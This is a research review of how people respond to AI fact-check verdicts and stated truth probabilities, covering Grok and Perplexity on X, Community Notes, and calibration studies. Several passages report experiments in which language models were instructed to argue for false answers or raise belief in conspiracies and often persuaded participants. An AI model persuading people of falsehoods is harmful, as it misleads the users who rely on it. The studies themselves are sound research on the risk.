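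"Unverifiable" lowered trust in three of the four cases, whereas "unsure" from an early ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, raised belief in false headlines. The two words can reflect different evidence. GPT-3.5 could not look anything up, and it was unsure about most true news because that news was not in its training data. But if a chatbot searches the web for a dramatic political story and still cannot confirm it, that is a reason to doubt the story.

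The chatbot's political slant made little difference. Correct "true" verdicts raised trust slightly more when the chatbot shared the reader's politics, but He and colleagues call this effect negligible. The effect was larger for headlines politically distant from the reader, where trust rose less if the reader also saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as closer to the middle.

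That response is reasonable. A conservative who hears a left-leaning chatbot confirm a story that helps the left has learned little, because a slanted source might confirm it whether or not it was true. By the same logic, conservatives should discount the chatbot when it says a story that helps the right is false, and give it more weight when it rejects a story that helps the left. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. People seem to have considered the chatbot's political slant only when it told them to believe something.

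In the second experiment, most liberals (89%) chose the left-leaning chatbot and most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one, which left few cases of disagreement to study. A false headline's politics affected how far trust in it fell, but the direction of the effect is unclear. He and colleagues write that trust fell less when a false headline matched the reader's politics. However, their coefficient for political distance is positive, which implies that trust fell less when the headline did not match. The second reading is plausible, since people would already distrust those headlines and have less trust to lose.

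*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) covers three experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model. According to He and colleagues, the model was as good at increasing belief as at decreasing it. Under Bayes' rule, belief should move equally in both directions if people start near 50% and find the arguments on both sides equally strong. If they start much lower, equally strong arguments should raise belief more than they lower it.

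### True news is harder to recognise

In all of these studies except the one on conspiracy theories, verdicts had more effect on true headlines than on false ones. A likely reason is that people are less sure about true news to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

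So people err towards doubt, at least in experiments. That may partly reflect the choice of stories. Fact-checkers had picked out all the false items, and they may tend to pick obviously dubious claims. A participant who suspects that a study about news contains many fakes also has good reason to lower their estimate for every headline.

Pfänder and Altay found that people were 0.78 standard deviations more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but found no evidence that they were worse at telling the true stories from the false ones. A reader who doubts all of the other side's news will reject many true stories. In Manghi's experiment, people rejected more true items after seeing the AI's probabilities, though the increase could have been due to chance.

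Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news. If that is right, an assistant could do a lot of good by saying "true" when it has grounds to. The fact-checks written by people in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment raised belief in true news, as did the correct "true" verdicts in the experiments by He and colleagues. ChatGPT's three correct "true" verdicts did not significantly raise belief, but they made people 11 points more willing to share those headlines.

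There is little other direct evidence on the effect of confirming true claims. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study of fact-checks about the Olympics (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that confirming accurate information strengthens belief in it. It also points out that a major 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checking was meant to cover favourable verdicts but left them out because there were too few studies. Most experiments on misinformation include true claims only for comparison with the false ones.

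The neglect matters if warnings make people doubt everything. Wack and Warren describe a 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also made true ones seem less credible. People get better at telling true claims from false ones only if belief in the false ones falls by more. Confirmations can have the opposite problem and make people more credulous about everything, although in experiments by He and colleagues a "true" verdict raised trust at least twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. This matters in practice because about half of the posts that users ask an assistant to check on X are true, according to the assistant's own verdicts.

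### Separate weights for good and bad news

To find out whether people treat "likely true" and "likely false" differently, researchers could estimate two weights instead of one. If r is the base rate and x is the assistant's number, the rule would be

change in log-odds = w × {ln[x/(1−x)] − ln[r/(1−r)]},

with one value of w for numbers above the base rate and another for numbers below it. Under Bayes' rule both values are 1, provided that the assistant is calibrated and the person's own evidence is independent of its number. If people gave less than full weight to both kinds of number, the two values would be equally low. A bias towards good or bad news would make them different.

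I found no experiment that estimates these two weights or compares responses to displayed probabilities above and below 50%. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, but their simple model uses a single weight of 0.8 for the AI's number across the whole scale. Their more flexible model allows the response to vary along the scale, but they do not report a separate estimate for each side.

Participants' accuracy is consistent with their treating low and high probabilities roughly equally. In the condition with three numbers, they ended about three percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by following the AI, both when they saw 24% and when they saw 81%. A large bias towards either kind of number would probably have made these shortfalls unequal, but a small one might not have, because accuracy changes only when a belief crosses 50%.

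People might also look less hard for evidence after seeing "likely true" than after seeing "likely false". Compared with participants who saw no probability, those who saw a number above 75% spent seven seconds less on a statement and were 11 percentage points less likely to use an outside source. For numbers below 25%, the reductions were about four seconds and 7 points. People may feel less need to check a claim they are told is probably true, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal reductions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that low numbers harmed the quality of people's own evidence more than high numbers did because low numbers are rare and so change beliefs more.

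The age-guessing task used by Kovach and colleagues gives separate results for two opposite labels, and people did not respond to them in proportion to the evidence. "More likely Under 21" was the stronger label. It should have lowered the estimate of someone 95% sure that a person was over 21 by 12 points, while "More likely Over 21" should have raised the estimate of someone only 5% sure by 8 points. Yet people with firm beliefs moved further after a contrary "over" label (29 points) than after a contrary "under" label (20 points).

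Learning how accurate the labels were did not correct this. Participants who saw the success rates rated the AI's "over" labels as 5.8 percentage points more accurate than participants who did not see them. For "under" labels, the difference was 3.9 points and not statistically significant. The age labels "over" and "under" don't clearly correspond to believing and doubting a claim, so this asymmetry may not carry over to "true" and "false".

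A fairly simple direct test would use a set of claims of which half are true, so that 20% and 80% would be equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Researchers would need to record people's beliefs with and without the number, as in the radiology experiment. They could also vary only the wording, because "20% likely to be true" and "80% likely to be false" mean the same thing. If people's beliefs moved further after one phrase than after the other, neither the prior nor the base rate could explain the difference.

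## Assistants that check claims on social media

On the social network X, anyone can tag the AI assistant Grok in a reply and ask whether the post above is true. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists some questions from a single day. One user asked whether air-conditioning companies mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000% (Grok's verdict was "true"), and another asked whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 ("false"). Grok posts its answer publicly below the question, giving a verdict and some reasons but seldom a probability.

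### Who asks, and about what

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok and to a similar assistant from the AI search company Perplexity, and most were about politics, economics and current events. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to the news site Indicator.

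Two other studies, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), sorted samples of Grok's conversations by purpose and found a larger share of fact-checks.

| Study | Months of 2025 | Interactions | Share that were fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September | All in English, with Grok or Perplexity | 7.6% |
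| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | 169,137 in many languages, with Grok | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | 41,735 in English, with Grok | 21.7% |

The two samples contain only posts that Grok answered, and Grok answers about 62% of the posts that tag it. Even if Grok answered every request for a fact-check, counting only answered posts would raise the 7.6% to only about 12%, so the studies probably also differ in what they count as a fact-check.

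People mostly use Grok in the middle of a conversation. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 80% of requests were replies in existing threads, and users who wanted a claim verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared. Mei and colleagues classified 19% of interactions as attempts to support the user's own side in an argument and 13.5% as debates with Grok itself (an interaction could fall into several categories). Some users also write "is this true?" to mock a post, not to check it.

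Grok's answers reach few people. The median reply had 44 views in one sample and 20 in the other, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of about 39,000 views. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok's posts also drew 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same thread. Any effect on beliefs is therefore likely to be concentrated among the people who ask Grok and the few others still reading the thread.

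Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the results. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both assistants rated those posts inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats.

### How often the verdicts are right

Renault and colleagues compared the assistants' verdicts on 100 posts with the ratings of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Even a perfect assistant would score well below 100%, because when two fact-checkers disagree, it can match at most one of them.

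We can roughly estimate accuracy from these figures by assuming that every post is true, false or uncertain, and that everyone's errors are independent and spread evenly over the two wrong categories. Fact-checkers who agree 64% of the time would then each be right about 79% of the time, Grok about 65% and Perplexity about 69%. If fact-checkers tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less than 79% of the time.

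The gap was smaller in a September 2026 version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The version of Grok that answers on X may also be weaker than the underlying model. When the researchers queried Grok 4 through the developer interface, it agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other in the original sample.

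The two assistants gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. On the rest, about a third, they disagreed less sharply, for example because only one was uncertain. A user who asks a single assistant doesn't see this disagreement.

In Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, volunteers write notes on posts, and X displays a note if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the assistants rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading. Not all of these were necessarily errors. When Wack and Warren had an AI model classify the notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true, 37% of the notes did not dispute the post's main claim but, for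 example, objected to its framing or added missing context.

Breaking news is harder for an assistant to check because it has little reliable material to search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war, in June 2025, and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts.

None of these comparisons shows how far to believe a particular verdict. Wack and Warren's data come closer. They took 200 requests for each of Grok's verdicts of true, false and mixed, and had a Perplexity model with web search judge the same posts without seeing Grok's answer. The table leaves out posts that Perplexity could not settle or called mixed.

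| Grok's verdict | Posts that Perplexity settled | Share it judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 177 | 84% |
| Mixed | 167 | 60% |
| False | 178 | 20% |

If Perplexity were always right, the last column would give the probability that a post with each verdict is true. A reader with no other evidence should then give a post an 84% chance of being true if Grok called it "true" and a 60% chance if Grok called it "mixed". Readers might easily take "mixed" as a reason for doubt, as people mostly did with "unverifiable" in the experiments by He and colleagues.

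But Perplexity is not always right, and two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes, so the real probabilities for "true" and "false" verdicts are probably closer to 50%. Agreement is higher here than in the comparison with fact-checkers partly because this comparison leaves out the uncertain cases, on which people and models disagree most.

### What the answers do to beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing an assistant's fact-check moved people's beliefs towards its verdict and made those beliefs more accurate. The researchers describe the effects as about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking.

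Glauser describes an experiment by Martel and Rand in which more than 14,000 Americans judged headlines, some of which carried warning labels from professional fact-checkers. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. A reduction of that size would lower a belief of 40% to about 29%.

Participants' beliefs moved less than Grok's verdicts seem to justify. Wack and Warren's figures imply that a "false" verdict is about 4.5 times as likely on a false post as on a true one. By Bayes' rule, a reader who gives a post a 40% chance of being true should lower that to 13% after a "false" verdict, if their evidence is independent of Grok's. The comparison is loose, because "comparable" covers a range of effects, the headlines were not posts that users had asked about, and a reader who doubts a post may already have seen some of the evidence that Grok cites. Participants also could not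 know how often such verdicts are right.

Republicans and Democrats also responded differently to a fact-check when they learned it came from Grok, but not when they learned it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok differed sharply by party too. Republicans presumably followed its fact-checks more, since they use Grok more.

A chatbot's political slant mattered little in the experiments by He and colleagues, but those chatbots had no public reputation. Participants learned each chatbot's leanings from its answers and a list of the news outlets it used. Grok is a well-known chatbot from a company Elon Musk owns, and people may have firm opinions about it before they read its answer. Grok's name is always visible on X, so the results with the name disclosed better indicate how people respond there.

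Some difference between the parties is reasonable if they disagree about how accurate Grok is, although at least one side must then be wrong. Grok rates Republicans' posts false more often than Democrats'. This is some evidence that it isn't simply biased towards Republicans, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

### Half of the doubted posts are true

People who ask Grok about a post often suspect that it is false. To find out how often they are right, Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok "is this true" or used one of three similar phrases. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts people asked about true or false, and it rated 51.4% of those true. This share varied little by topic, from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and climate.

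This figure relies on Grok's own judgment, but correcting it with Perplexity's answers gives a similar result, about 50%. Of all the posts, including those that received a mixed verdict or a refusal, Grok rated 40% true and 38% false.

Other systems for checking claims say "true" much less often.

| System | Share of verdicts that say "true" |
|---|---|
| Grok, on posts that users asked about | 51.4% |
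| Community Notes written on the same posts | 27.3% |
| 39 professional fact-checking organisations | 8.0% |

The middle row overstates what readers see. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that one of these posts was not misleading. X displayed none of them, even though raters marked them "helpful" more often than the critical notes (61% of the time, compared with 50%), because its rules allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear.

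Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they tend to choose ones that look false. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. At Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers, the share was 74%. So the share seems to depend largely on who picks the claims.

When a system flags only posts it considers false, readers have to decide what the absence of a flag means. X displayed a critical note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are correct, a note is about 4.4 times as likely on a false post as on a true one, so a reader who gave a post a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 19% on seeing a note. The absence of a note is almost as common on false posts (93.0%) as on true ones (98.4%), so it should raise the same estimate only to about 51%.

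People may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. An assistant that answers every question avoids this problem, as long as it also confirms true claims.

People who misjudge the share of true claims would misread Grok's verdicts. Someone who takes the figures from Wack and Warren at face value and has no other evidence should be 84% confident in a post that Grok calls true. They would be only 29% confident if they wrongly assumed that 8% of the posts Grok checks are true because fact-checkers confirm 8% of claims.

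Most people do not seem to make that mistake. In a survey of 1,000 American adults in September 2026, Wack and Warren asked how often Grok answers "true" when people ask it to check a claim. The median estimate was between 45% and 54%, a range that includes the actual figure. People could still misjudge how accurate Grok's answers are.

In the 2026 data, Grok typically replied within a minute. When X eventually displayed a note on a post, the note typically appeared about seven hours after someone first asked Grok. Askers therefore usually have to judge Grok's answer without a note to compare it with, which makes its verdicts more important. Grok may also be displacing the notes. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou in which the number of notes, contributors and ratings fell below the earlier trend after Grok's launch. The launch affected all of X at once, so other changes at the time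 could have contributed.

### What a platform would have to record

Public posts show what people ask, what the assistant answers and whether other sources agree, but not what anyone believed before or after reading the answer. Someone who asks "is this true?" might think the claim has a 10% chance of being true, or 50%, or even 95% if they want support in an argument.

What people do after seeing an assistant's verdict is a poor measure of what they believe. People who accept the verdict have little reason to reply, while people who reject it may argue, so replies make rejection look more common than it is. Deleting a post doesn't necessarily show a change of belief either, because a person can delete it out of embarrassment and still believe it.

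Experiments with simulated feeds can randomise what people see, but they often measure behaviour as well. In one from September 2025, Hegemann found that fact-checks by AI and Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts more than checks by independent fact-checkers did. The experiment randomised the post, the type of fact-check (if any), the profile picture and the number of earlier reactions (*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, LSE USAPP blog, 2025). A platform could vary most of these for real users. But engagement doesn't show how much belief changed, since someone who stops sharing a post may have lowered their belief in it from 90% to 70% or from 50% to 5%.

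To measure how people respond to a truth probability, X or a similar platform would need to do several things that it has no need to do for ordinary use:

- Have the assistant state a probability for one specific claim, and log that number with the exact wording and the model version.
- Ask a random sample of users how likely they think the claim is, from 0% to 100%, after they read the answer. Ask only some of them beforehand as well, to limit anchoring.
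- Withhold the answer for a few minutes from a small random group and ask them too, which shows what people believe without it.
- Have independent fact-checkers judge a random sample of the claims, to test calibration.

Randomising the number is harder, because a platform should not display probabilities that it knows to be wrong. Comparing different claims does not isolate the number's effect, because posts rated 90% differ from posts rated 60% in many ways that readers can see for themselves. Readers would probably believe the posts rated 90% more even without the assistant.

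Two good models often give different answers about the same claim, as Grok and Perplexity do. If both were calibrated, a platform could randomly choose which model's probability to show each user without misleading anyone. The platform would have to leave out the models' names or use the same name for both, since Grok's name alone changes how people respond.

Suppose one model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and another gives it 80%, a difference of 0.98 in log-odds. If otherwise similar users who see these numbers end up at 55% and 65% respectively, their beliefs differ by 0.42 in log-odds, so they gave the assistant's number a weight of about 0.43. Random assignment makes the two groups' own evidence the same on average, so this calculation would not require anyone's prior belief. Researchers would still need the priors and the independent fact-checkers' verdicts to work out whether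 0.43 was too low.

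## Whether users learn how reliable an assistant is

How much users should rely on a stated probability depends on the assistant's record, which few users ever see written down. They could still learn from experience how often the assistant is right. But its average accuracy doesn't show whether the claims it calls 80% likely are true 80% of the time. For example, two assistants could each judge 75% of claims correctly while one always states 75% confidence and the other always states 95%. A user who knew only their average accuracy could not tell which assistant's stated confidence to trust.

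### Learning an assistant's average accuracy

Bayes' rule also sets out how a user should revise an opinion of an assistant. The usual method, the Beta-Bernoulli model, treats the user's starting opinion as a record of imaginary past answers. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, seven right and three wrong. If the next three answers are wrong, the combined record is 7 right out of 13, so the user should now expect it to be right 54% of the time. In general,

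new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f),

where p is the starting estimate, S is the number of answers it is worth, and c and f count the correct and false answers since then. A firmer opinion should move less. If the 70% were worth a hundred answers, three errors should lower it only to 68%.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 Americans with this benchmark. Participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks of ten questions each: finding grammatical errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and stated how likely they thought the assistant was to be right next time.

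To estimate S, the researchers asked participants before each task how reliable they would consider the assistant if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If someone rates it 70% reliable and expects to move to 73% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one, their opinion carries about as much weight as ten answers.

Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would match the benchmark). At that rate, the user in the example would end at 62% after three errors, instead of the benchmark's 54%. Because the benchmark is based on people's own forecasts, they also moved roughly half as far as they had said they would. The 0.52 slope includes only the updates for which those forecasts were coherent, which were fewer than half of the total, but looser inclusion rules gave similar slopes of 0.47 to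 0.49.

A slope of one half could mean that people move half as far as they should after every answer, or that they ignore many answers and respond fully to the others. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to separate these possibilities. Participants did not change their stated estimate at all after 67.3% of answers. For the answers after which they did change it, the slope was 0.95, compared with 0.49 for all answers.

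The answers people gave therefore look much more like long pauses and full-sized moves than like a steady half-response, but this doesn't show what people were thinking. Suppose each error should lower someone's estimate by six points but lowers it by only three, and they move the slider only when it is six points away from their estimate. Their answers will alternate between no change and a drop of six. Someone who ignores every second error and responds fully to the rest would give the same answers. So Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.95 as a description of what people reported, not as the rate at which they learned.

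Participants who never moved the slider in all 30 rounds stayed an average of 29.5 points from the assistant's real accuracy, so they had not simply guessed right at the start. Everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

People also carried opinions from one task to the next. An opinion ten points higher at the end of one task went with one about three points higher at the start of another. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, since the tasks were unrelated. Some carryover would be reasonable if assistants that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but people seem to overestimate this tendency. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. A user whose assistant plans good holidays may therefore give too much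 weight to its truth probabilities.

### When nobody supplies the right answer

Participants in that experiment learned the correct answer every time, but people who ask an assistant whether a claim is true usually don't, at least not soon. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

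Participants first answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

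| Participants' view of the fifth question | Correct answers shown after each conversation | Switched, helpful record | Switched, unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

When people saw the correct answers, they trusted the unhelpful assistant much less. When they did not, its record made no significant difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

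The 61% in the first row is partly reasonable, though it looks like a failure to learn. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance. A user can also reasonably keep some trust in the assistant after four errors. Someone who first expected it to be right 80% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of ten observed answers, should still expect it to be right 57% of the time after four errors. If they gave it the weight of only four answers, their estimate should fall to 40%, and they should lean towards whichever answer the assistant argues against.

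The experiments without feedback also gave people very little to learn from. Both the helpful and the unhelpful assistant agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in two, always on questions the participant had felt confident about. Participants could therefore identify the unhelpful one only by the quality of its arguments. In ordinary life, people's confident beliefs are probably right more often than they were on these questions, where 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A bad assistant would then contradict what its users know more often than a good one would. Jones and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why earlier studies found that people could judge human advisers without feedback.

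Still, people noticed some of the assistant's errors but did not use them to judge how reliable it was. In the early conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the correct answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. People who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation.

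Trust in the AI also started high, so a good record could add little to it. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and showed everyone the correct answers, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the fifth conversation, 90% of those who disagreed with the AI switched if it had always been right, which was not a significant increase, and 55% switched if it had been right half the time.

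True answers were easier to argue for only when people were already confident. In the first experiment, where people were unsure about the last question, the assistant persuaded 76% of them when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the true answer gave the assistant an advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Most of that difference came from people who were confident and already right.

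Part of truth's advantage may have come from the assistants conceding. They did so in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Without those conversations, the overall advantage was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), although it was still linked to people's confidence.

These assistants were told to persuade, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. People might resist more when they would lose something by being wrong. An assistant that is wrong by accident might also argue less skilfully than one told to persuade.

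### Whether people stay able to check

Without feedback, users have to catch an assistant's errors themselves, which takes some ability to judge claims alone. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether that ability changed over four weeks. In three sessions, two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether pictures with headlines were real news or AI-generated fakes. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, judged it again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers used only items that the chatbot had classified correctly in advance.

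Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people afterwards judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

If that decline is real, users will find it harder to judge the probabilities an assistant states. Users who can't recognise a fake have little evidence to set against a mistaken "80% likely to be true". They will also miss many of the assistant's mistakes, and so overestimate its accuracy.

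The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, though. People also judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot that day, which better measures what they could do on their own. Their accuracy on those items fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain some of the steeper fall later in the session.

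The study also had no comparison group that did the same task without a chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so the decline might have come from boredom or from harder fakes in the last session. Each person judged only four new items alone per session, the whole pool contained 49 items, and 38 of the 105 people who began the study either dropped out or failed attention checks. The 15-point decline justifies a larger study with a control group, but it doesn't yet show that chatbots make people worse at judging news.

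The study gives better reason to doubt that the conversations taught people much. Accuracy at the start of a session did not improve over the month, yet 18 of the 67 participants went from being sceptical to saying that the AI had taught them to recognise false information. People who wrongly believe their judgment has improved may give it too much weight against the probability the assistant states, the error Agarwal and colleagues found among fact-checkers.

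### Learning what 80% means

To learn how reliable an assistant's stated confidence is, people have to track how often the assistant is right at each level of confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. They guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the only useful information was the AI's confidence.

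The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy varied between versions. The table shows how often people guessed correctly.

| Version of the AI | When it was usually right | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
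| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well. The reversed version was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to correct for it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a rule much like Grether's:

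log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence.

Here b is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly a person responds to differences in its confidence. Someone who takes the AI's stated probability at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Before any feedback, the average participant had b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 80% as about 83%. By the last round with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9, so people gave the AI an even chance of being right when it stated about 66%. It actually had an even chance of being right when it stated 75%, so people had corrected for most of its overconfidence.

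This is encouraging, but the task was far easier than learning whether an AI is right 80% of the time when it displays 80%. None of the four versions was calibrated. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that even the standard AI was right about 96% of the time when it displayed 60%, and that the overconfident one was right about 26% of the time when it displayed 70% and 95% of the time when it displayed 80%. Because accuracy changed so sharply, people could do well by finding a single cut-off in the displayed confidence. They never had to tell whether an AI displaying 80% was right 80% of the time or 65% of the time.

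Participants also had no knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues studied fact-checkers who did have such knowledge, but who knew from the start that the AI's probabilities were calibrated. None of these experiments required people to find out from experience whether an assistant's truth probabilities for factual claims are calibrated.

Errors at high confidence should teach people the most. A user might wonder whether an assistant's "95%" means 95% or only 75%. An error on such a claim is five times as likely if it means 75%, while a correct answer is only about 1.3 times as likely if it means 95%, so it takes seven correct answers to make up for one error. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found in a betting game that even a few answers with inaccurate confidence damaged people's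 trust, which recovered very slowly. Bayes' rule roughly predicts such a slow recovery, so it isn't necessarily an overreaction.

However, learning that an AI is miscalibrated can lower people's trust in its confidence score even when its answers deserve more weight than that score suggests. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that helping people to recognise miscalibration lowered their trust in the score from 4.9 to 4.2 when the AI was overconfident, and from 4.9 to 4.3 when it was underconfident.

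Finding out whether an assistant's "80%" claims are true 80% of the time also takes a lot of checking. Suppose a user initially thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 80% or 65%. If the user checks 20 of these claims and 16 are true, the probability that the rate is 80% rises only from 50% to 75%. If the user checks 50 and 40 are true, it rises to 94%. An assistant that used ten different probabilities equally often would have to judge about 500 claims to produce 50 at "80%".

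Users could learn faster by assuming that an assistant exaggerates in a similar way at every probability it states, because each claim they checked would help them interpret all its probabilities. But a new version of the model may exaggerate differently, and the old version's record would then be a poor guide.

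## Whether the stated confidence is itself reliable

Researchers can check far more of an assistant's answers than any one user can. Their audits show that answers with the same stated confidence can be correct at very different rates, depending on the model, the task and where the number comes from.

### Where the number comes from

One source of a confidence figure is the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token, which Agarwal and colleagues used to score GPT-4o's judgments. For a longer answer, developers can average the probabilities of its tokens. But token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a false answer can be very predictable. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) asked a very small model for capital cities, and for one country it gave the former capital with an average token probability of 94%.

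Developers can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If six out of eight match, the confidence is 75%. This takes several times as much computing, and *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) points out that it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

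The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This gives verbalised confidence, the only kind most users see. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Confidence in an answer also differs from a truth probability. A model that answers "false" with 90% confidence gives the claim a 10% chance of being true.

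How a truth probability is obtained from a model can matter a lot. Agarwal and colleagues got probabilities from GPT-4o in two ways, by using its token probabilities and by asking it to state a probability, and recalibrated both sets. The model was right on 73.3% of statements with the token-based probabilities and 67.5% with the stated ones, which is barely better than calling every statement true (66%). Based on how people in their experiment responded to each probability, they predict that people would judge 74.1% of statements correctly with the token-based probabilities and 69.9% with the stated ones. Both sets were calibrated, so the difference comes from how informative they were.

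Other models may show the opposite pattern. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which chat models' stated confidence was more reliable than their token probabilities. Developers often have to rely on stated confidence because they can't easily get token probabilities from recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agarwal and colleagues had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to state its probabilities, and many of the numbers it gave appeared to be rounded.

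Models can also give too high a probability to a claim on an unfamiliar topic simply because someone asked about it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) proposes having the model invent alternatives to the claim and rate those too. If it gives 80% to each of three incompatible claims, the numbers can't all be right, and rescaling them to total 100% leaves each with about 33%.

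### Calibration and ranking

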